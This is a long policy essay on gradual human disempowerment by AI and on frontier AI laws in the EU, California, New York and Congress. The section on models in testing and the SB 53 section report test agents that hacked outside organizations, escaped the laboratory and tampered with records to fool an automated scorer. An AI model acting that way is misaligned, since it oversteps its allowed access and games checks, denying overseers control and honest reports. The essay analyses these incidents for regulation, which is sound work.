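People's economic influence comes mostly from work. Employers need staff, so staff can bargain, strike or quit, and what they spend their wages on determines much of what companies make. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the jobs that required thinking, but AI can compete for those too. Employers who would rather keep people may not be able to afford it, because a company whose staff check every AI decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that skips the checks.

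Culture has depended on people to make it and live by it, so a set of beliefs that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That constraint would not apply to AI systems that write most of the songs, news and jokes and increasingly talk to one another. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticizes much of the thesis but thinks this is a very good point.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that gets its revenue from AI with "rentier states", which get theirs from oil or other natural resources. The rulers of rentier states need little tax from ordinary citizens and often give them correspondingly little attention.

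A loss in any of these areas tends to speed up the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favor AI. People who get their news and much of their companionship from chatbots may come to see handing over more decisions to AI as natural, and vote accordingly. People who lose their wages will turn to the government for support just as the government comes to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to make up for failures in another shifts the burden to a system that may be weakening too.

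### A state that lives off AI profits

Suppose a country earns 100 units a year, 60 of them as pay and 40 as profits. The government taxes pay at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income but halves total pay.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Pay | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 170 |
| Tax on pay | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 34 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 43 |
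| Share of revenue from pay | 69% | 21% |

The government is now 65% richer and depends much less on its workers. Before the change, losing a tenth of the workforce to emigration would have cost it about 7% of its revenue, plus the tax on whatever profits those workers helped to make. Now it would lose about 2%. An AI company that earns a tenth of the profits pays nearly four times as much tax as a tenth of the workforce does. When their interests conflict, a finance minister will be tempted to favor the company.

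With these invented figures, the government could still treat people well, and it would have more money to do so. Norway gets a great deal of revenue from oil and has one of the world's most accountable governments. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay tax on their wages. This suggests that a country's institutions at the time of the shift matter a great deal, so it would be much better to strengthen them beforehand.

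### What a ceiling on AI would change

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that is good enough, cheap and available in large numbers, but the AI doesn't have to be better than the best clerk or tax inspector. If an AI service does a clerk's job acceptably for $10,000 a year, employers have little reason to pay a person much more than that, and falling computing costs will probably keep making the service cheaper.

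A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop gradual disempowerment. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but gradual disempowerment can happen without any system planning it, as each company and ministry buys AI simply because it works.

A ceiling would probably slow the process, though. If AI stayed worse than people at some kinds of work, people would keep those jobs, and their pay might rise. When AI can do nine-tenths of a project and only an engineer can do the rest, the engineer can bargain for higher pay. How much this would help depends on how many people the remaining work employs. People can also follow the reasoning of a human-level system more easily than that of a superintelligence, so companies that kept human supervisors would be at less of a disadvantage.

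Davidson expects that, if alignment succeeds, leaders will have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them when they are about to lose control. A permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out this help, but human-level advisers could give many of the same warnings. Institutions also change so slowly that the extra time a ban gives them to adapt is probably worth more than the lost help.

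### The falling share of pay in the United States

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of the economy's income should be falling, as it is in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (everything that people, companies and the government earn from producing the country's output), while corporate profits made up a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy in Nearly a Century*, 2026).

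The timing of the decline only partly fits an AI explanation. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, pay's share falls from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.7% in 2022, then gradually to 50.9% by 2025. More than a third of the total decline since 2021 happened in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The drop of 1.3 points between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 fits better, but it compares one quarter with a full-year average.

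The share can be low without AI. It was 49.5% in 1929, the first year for which the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis has a figure. Many more Americans then worked for themselves on farms and in shops, so their earnings didn't count as employee pay. Something similar may be happening on a smaller scale now. Popular Information, a newsletter that blames weaker labor protections, criticizes a proposed federal rule on classifying workers as independent contractors. A builder who becomes a contractor can do the same job for less money, none of which counts as employee pay.

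Housing is another possible cause. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out that the national accounts count the rent homeowners could have charged as income. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68%, while rental income rose by 92%. ITIF concludes that the problem is a shortage of houses, not weak wage growth. But rent can't be the whole explanation, because profits are also at a record high.

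The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, traces the rise in profits to many industries. From 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 590% in fossil fuels and 292% in chemicals, which are largely drugs, while the economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. Replacing oil workers with AI can't explain much of the rise in fossil fuel profits. Profits from computers and electronics rose by 303%, and some of that surely came from selling chips to AI companies. AI may be reducing workers' share of income by raising chip companies' profits, even where it hasn't replaced any workers.

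Bargaining power also affects workers' share of national income. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes workers' position as much worse than during the pandemic, when employers were struggling to hire. Because the fall has so many possible explanations, the national figure is weak evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. It would be stronger evidence if pay fell fastest in the occupations where AI had improved most, or in the companies that used it most heavily.

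### Call centers

Call center work is a better test of AI's effect on jobs than the whole economy, because chatbots can do much of it. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight showed fewer workers than a year earlier. Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries.

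This looks like the start of a real but slow change. Employment has fallen by about 2% a year, a rate at which it would take about 35 years to halve. But better voice systems could suddenly speed up the fall, and companies that have stopped replacing staff who leave may later begin to dismiss people.

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes much more than call centers, is still hiring. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and the industry association reported a gain of about 60,000 workers that year. Some jobs may be moving there because of AI. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that software that can smooth over differences in language makes it easier to trade labor between countries. If she is right, AI would first help Philippine workers compete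 with American ones, and perhaps later replace both.

Even a collapse of call center work wouldn't establish the wider thesis, because whole occupations have disappeared before and most of the people in them found other work. AI would be different if it also took the jobs that displaced workers moved into. Revelio's data is a little worrying on that point. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and AI can do much of that work too.

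### The persuasion experiments

Experiments on persuasion are relevant to the cultural side of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with almost 19,000 conversations in total. In the first three, people discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

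Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Eight hours of coaching with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with control conversations, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more.

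The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion also correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This fits the idea that cheap, competent substitutes are enough, since an AI that argues no better than a good debater can still win by writing five times as much.

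However, five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People also rarely choose to debate a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

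Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finds no sign that AI persuasion is working outside the laboratory, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Campaigns may be slow to adopt new tools, but the lack of evidence is still a good reason to doubt that AI already controls what people think.

These results are strong evidence against the fear that chatbots will convert large numbers of people to new views. They are weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture, which is mostly about who produces what people read and watch over decades. An eight-week study of one policy can't show how growing up with AI companions affects someone. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

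### Would the owners of AI keep control?

Davidson's main objection is that people will still own the machines. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those at more than 50% and give people the money. On this view, a few people will probably become enormously powerful, rather than everyone losing power. Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

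The distinction may not comfort most people much. Someone with no job, few shares and no political leverage has lost their influence whether it went to a machine or to a billionaire. Davidson accepts this, and grants that market competition could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it. But the distinction matters for policy, because if human owners keep control, the old remedies for inequality have a chance of working and a government knows whom to tax.

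Defenders of the thesis reply that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the taxes it collects. Shareholders might likewise own companies whose AI systems make every decision, in ways the shareholders can't follow. Owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property, and a person who lives entirely off shares has no wage to fall back on if the state seizes the shares.

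The comparison with kings supports the defenders' case less than it seems to. English kings lost power through open conflict, rather than by giving it up in small steps for convenience. Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war, and Parliament drove out James II. Owners who see their control slipping would probably resist too, and they would have good AI to help them.

Much of the dispute is about whom the AI obeys. Davidson asks why a president or chief executive with well-aligned AI would let it act against their interests. But a company will probably align its AI with its own interests rather than its chief executive's, and large organizations already outlast and constrain the people nominally in charge of them. The board may replace a chief executive who orders the AI to put human control ahead of profit. This seems a good reason to expect individual leaders to have less freedom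 than Davidson assumes, but a weaker reason to expect that shareholders, boards and governments would all lose control.

Davidson similarly argues that people with money decide which cultural products sell, even if AI makes all of them. But culture also shapes what people want to buy. When he tried to construct the strongest version of the gradual disempowerment thesis, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers like products that flatter them, and come to believe that it's fine for AI to use more and more resources for its own ends. He still considers this much less worrying than AI that seeks power outright.

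He also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better. That may well be true of many decisions. The danger is that people lose the ability to take back control if the AI turns out to be less well aligned than they thought.

### Can voters correct the problem in time?

In a democracy, people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Retired people mostly don't work or serve in the army, yet their votes often make governments afraid to cut their pensions. So institutions sometimes look after people they don't need. But pensioners also have working relatives, and nearly every younger voter hopes to collect a pension one day. It is hard to know how secure pensions would be in a country where hardly anyone worked and a few companies paid most of the tax.

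Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, unlike a coup or a sudden AI takeover. He suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people will know more and have better AI to help. This is reasonable for detailed solutions but riskier for protections that depend on bargaining power, because workers can get better terms while employers and governments still need them.

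Gradual change can also be hard to resist, even when most people dislike where it leads. Each time AI replaces workers, it may lower prices or shorten a waiting list, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. By the time the total effect is obvious, hospitals and tax offices may have no staff left who know how to do the work without AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. AI depends on investment, electricity, customers and political peace. Mass unemployment could disrupt all of these, which might stall AI before people lost all control. Stalling AI this way would involve a lot of hardship, and it wouldn't happen in a country that kept its unemployed fed and entertained.

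### Taxes and ownership

On paper, redistribution could easily make up for the workers' losses in the invented country above. Their pay after tax fell from 42 units to 21, and raising the tax on the 170 units of profit from 20% to about 32% would replace the 21 units they lost. Kulveit and colleagues favor progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to fund such payments and partly to support human participation in the economy.

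Collecting the tax would be harder, because companies can move profits to other countries and threaten to move their data centers. A yearly payment would also leave people dependent on the government that makes it. A future parliament could cut the payment, and people who no longer worked would have fewer ways to object.

Shares in the AI companies, or in a broad fund, would be harder to take away from people than government benefits. But if people can sell their shares, many poor households will do so in the first bad year. If the state holds the fund for everyone, the government gets both the money and the shareholder votes. Individual accounts that pay dividends, can't be sold and carry their own voting rights would do more to preserve people's influence, though small shareholders seldom vote. The shares would also be much cheaper to buy before AI profits arrive than after.

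### Jobs reserved for people

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI may do in some areas. But oversight can become a formality. An official who has to review 400 AI recommendations a day will approve nearly all of them, and will get the blame when one is wrong.

Reserving ordinary jobs, such as call center work, for people would protect their incomes for a while but preserve very little of their influence. A strike gives workers leverage because the employer needs the work done. If the law keeps a person in a job that a machine could do for almost nothing, the employer loses little when that person walks out, and may even welcome it.

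In some roles, a person can stop something by refusing to go along with it. A jury can acquit, a judge can release a prisoner, and soldiers can decline to fire. Their power comes from the law or from physical control, so it does not depend on their being cheaper than a machine. A country could reserve a fairly small number of these positions for humans without giving up most of AI's economic benefits. It would need to limit caseloads and train people to do the work without AI, so that they could judge what they were approving.

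### Measuring human influence

People can't respond to a gradual loss of human influence unless someone measures it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence in the economy, culture and politics, but acknowledge that this is difficult. In the United States, for example, workers' share of income can fall for reasons other than AI, such as a housing shortage or a change in how employers classify their staff.

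Some narrower measures would be more useful. A treasury can publish how much of its revenue comes from wages. An agency can record how often its staff overrule AI recommendations, although a rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. Planting errors in some recommendations would help distinguish the two. A ministry could try running a service without AI for one day each year and report what failed.

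Publishing a number doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, but a legislature could decide in advance what should happen if a measure crosses a threshold. For example, if pay fell below a set share of income, the tax on profits would rise, and payments to citizens would rise with it. Companies would fight over the definitions, and a later government could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly, and people would know that they were losing something.

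## Laws on powerful AI models that apply below superintelligence

Most measures against gradual disempowerment are still proposals, but the European Union and California already have laws in force against the more sudden hazards, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws apply to general models above a certain size or ability, however far those models are from superintelligence. If the laws work, it matters much less that a superintelligence-only ban would not cover those models.

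### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the company can contest this by showing that the model poses no systemic risk.

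Smaller models aren't automatically exempt. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that a model below the threshold can also pose systemic risk, for example because of its wide reach or the software around it. The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that was unusually good at hacking as posing systemic risk, provided it knew the model existed.

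Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing a systemic-risk model, and must assess and reduce its risks. Most do this through a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company estimates how likely and severe each risk is, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a longer list of risks that companies should also look for, including harm to democratic processes. Meta has not signed the code (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), so it has to show compliance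 in some other way.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The office probably has the legal power to take a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model among the office's powers. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, repeated this in September after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the office can't take a model off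 the market and that its strongest power is the fine. He may be right in practice, because the office would depend on the company to carry out the recall and might have little except a fine to use against one that refused.

The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). MLex counted more than 30 recipients, about one company per member of the unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

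### Models that are still in testing

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. This exemption is a serious problem for regulating misaligned agents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters apparently didn't consider that a model might leave the laboratory on its own.

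The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

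Uuk's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company would benefit from its own failure to contain a model. But if the law applies only once the model escapes, it comes too late to require a secure test environment or a working shutdown. Lagodinsky thinks developers may have to reduce risks before launch, because the danger starts when the technology exists, before the public gets it.

The AI Office may soon have to settle the question. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission says that in its first requests to developers of the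 most advanced models, it asks, among other things, whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. It also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss loss of control.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

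The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a far lower bar than mass death. But the model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
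- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The cyber clause arguably wouldn't cover an attack supervised by a person, such as a criminal gang guiding an AI through an attack on a hospital network. Yet an attack with human guidance may be more dangerous than one without it.

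Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in immediate danger.

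The July attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met the definition of a critical safety incident. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Nobody was hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July agents tampered with records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a test's scorer isn't a safety control. A state that wants early warning of misalignment should probably require companies to report serious near misses too.

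### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments three months later removed a ban on large developers deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". They also removed the requirement for an annual independent audit, the protections for whistleblowers, and the coverage of models trained on a frontier model's outputs (distillation). The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

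As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, but it improves on California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and that period starts once they have good reason to believe one has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, though it covers ownership and contact details rather than safety. More usefully, a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so it could require better reporting without waiting for the legislature.

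Neither state directly forbids a company from releasing a model it knows is dangerous. The company must explain how it handles the danger and follow what it has published.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June

At the federal level, the Trump administration delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting for advanced AI releases because the president didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A few weeks later, the White House issued a weaker order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release and ruled out mandatory licensing.

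On June 12, days after that order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws, which it said the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. Just Security's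 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the company objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over such flaws.

On June 26 the government let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days.

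### Can a government stop a model already in use?

The June order shows that a government can stop a closed model very quickly, even a popular one. The model's parameters stay on the company's servers, so customers lose access as soon as the company cuts it off. This makes a closed model easier to withdraw than most dangerous products, such as cars with faulty brakes, which the carmaker has to track down one by one.

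Stopping the model also harmed safety in some ways. Chatham House points out that the order shut out security specialists at partner organizations abroad, who may have been using the models for defense. The original terms could also have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government. And if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, an attacker could have switched to it.

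The legal basis was weak. The department probably relied on export rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Rozenshtein thinks these rules fit sharing a model's parameters fairly well, but not letting a customer type questions to a model on a distant server. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted the existing law covered it. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the department itself has said that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

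Because Anthropic complied at once, the order's success doesn't show that a court would have upheld it. A company with more to lose, or less interest in good relations with the government, might have kept its model running while it sued.

The larger problem is that the government set no standard. It didn't publish what level of danger justified the order or what Anthropic had to do to end it, and it reportedly planned no similar order for comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting the company over military uses of Claude, celebrated the decision. Without a standard, it's hard to tell whether that dispute influenced the order. In Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, the expert Phillips-Robins says that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that Congress should write a law for this.

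The order also changed the voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because developers know the government may use export controls against them. This threat may well encourage companies to submit their models for testing, but it gives officials considerable power that no legislature voted for.

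### Two proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would provide a firmer legal basis. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 with one cosponsor from each party. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without first joining a testing program at the Department of Energy, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Testers would run classified evaluations and try to break the safeguards with attacks at least as strong as real ones.

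According to Legisletter, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but doesn't set a passing score. A company could presumably do badly and still release the model. The department would report the results to Congress with proposals for standards, licensing and, in extreme cases, nationalization. The department would also have to assess superintelligence, which the bill defines more loosely than the *Statement on Superintelligence* does. Its definition covers AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and might modify itself to escape control.

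The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, has duties close to California's but adds mandatory audits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's AI center to check whether they follow their own frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. In exchange, for three years states couldn't enforce laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. That would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the federal duties would need to be in place before the state ones stopped being enforced.

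| Law or proposal | What it covers | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
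| S. 2938 | Models above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft as of June 2026 |

### Which hazards the rules name

If lawmakers write mostly about sudden disasters, we would expect these rules to name biological weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned agents much more often than concentrated power or gradual disempowerment. We check this in the next table, counting California and New York as one because they share a definition.

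| Hazard | EU act and code | California and New York | June export order | S. 2938 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as weaponization | Probably, as a catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if no human oversees the AI | Yes | Yes, as threats to infrastructure | Yes |
| Misaligned agents | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, as evading control | No | Yes, including deception of operators | Probably, as a catastrophic risk |
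| Concentration of power | Partly, as harm to democracy | No | No | Partly, as loss of civil liberties | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, as harm to society | No | No | Partly, as harm to labor markets | Partly, as job losses |

The difference is as large as expected. The first three hazards get a clear "yes" in 11 of 15 cells, and the last two in none of 10. The partial entries are also weak. The Great American draft would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and it would fund forecasts for at least 15 occupations. These measures would help people anticipate a loss of influence, but wouldn't restore any of it.

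The definition in the state laws excludes both remaining hazards almost completely. A loss of influence over 20 years isn't a "single incident". A coup could succeed without killing 50 people or damaging any property, and a model that obeyed a plotter wouldn't be evading its user's control. The definition also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California probably had little choice about that, but as a result it can do very little about a president's AI workforce.

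The omission is understandable, because a developer can test whether a model helps people make a virus but not whether selling the model will make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. These harms depend mostly on who uses AI and for what, so taxes, limits on police and military use, and rules for government purchasing would probably address them better than a law on models. But few legislatures have passed such measures with AI in mind, and a good law on frontier models could give the false impression that these harms are already covered.

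### Compute thresholds and better training methods

Every model law in the table relies on training compute to some extent, except perhaps the Great American draft, whose summary gives only a revenue threshold. Compute is convenient because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training gets more efficient.

Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability took 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite, reaching the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A developer could then build a model as capable as those that concerned the legislature without having any obligations under SB 53. Some of the strongest models of 2026 may already be below the law's threshold.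 The EU's lower threshold would delay the same problem by only about two years.

Developers can also use more compute as it gets cheaper, which keeps many frontier models above the compute threshold, but models behind the frontier can still fall below it. If a level of hacking ability was dangerous in 2026, it will still be dangerous in 2028, when a much smaller company can afford it, unless defenders have caught up. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

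Distillation makes this worse, because a developer can train a fairly cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. New York's original act had a clause covering such models, and removing it looks like a mistake.

Legislators can update the thresholds. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding direct measures of ability. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The federal framework avoids the problem of outdated thresholds by covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". But if officials keep updating which models count as "today's", a model could fall outside the definition without becoming any safer.

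The EU's combination seems the best of these. Companies can tell early whether a model will exceed the compute threshold, and the power to designate smaller models allows for exceptions. The regulator still has to find those exceptions, which would be hard with 36 people.

### Companies that assess themselves

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It must describe how it uses outside experts, but it doesn't have to use any. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so promising more in the framework increases its legal risk. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

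Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

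Self-assessment has some value. Developers know their models best, and the public knows about the misuse cases and escaped agents described in earlier sections largely because companies investigated themselves. A published framework also gives employees and journalists specific commitments to hold the company to. But the companies' findings were most convincing where outsiders had seen the evidence, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July attack.

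The EU comes closer to that standard, because the AI Office can demand access to a model and run its own tests. The office has also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The auditors in the Great American draft would help too, but the developer would hire its own auditor, and auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The threat of losing a license might keep auditors honest, but legislators could at least have the regulator choose them.

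### Unreleased models and open-weight models

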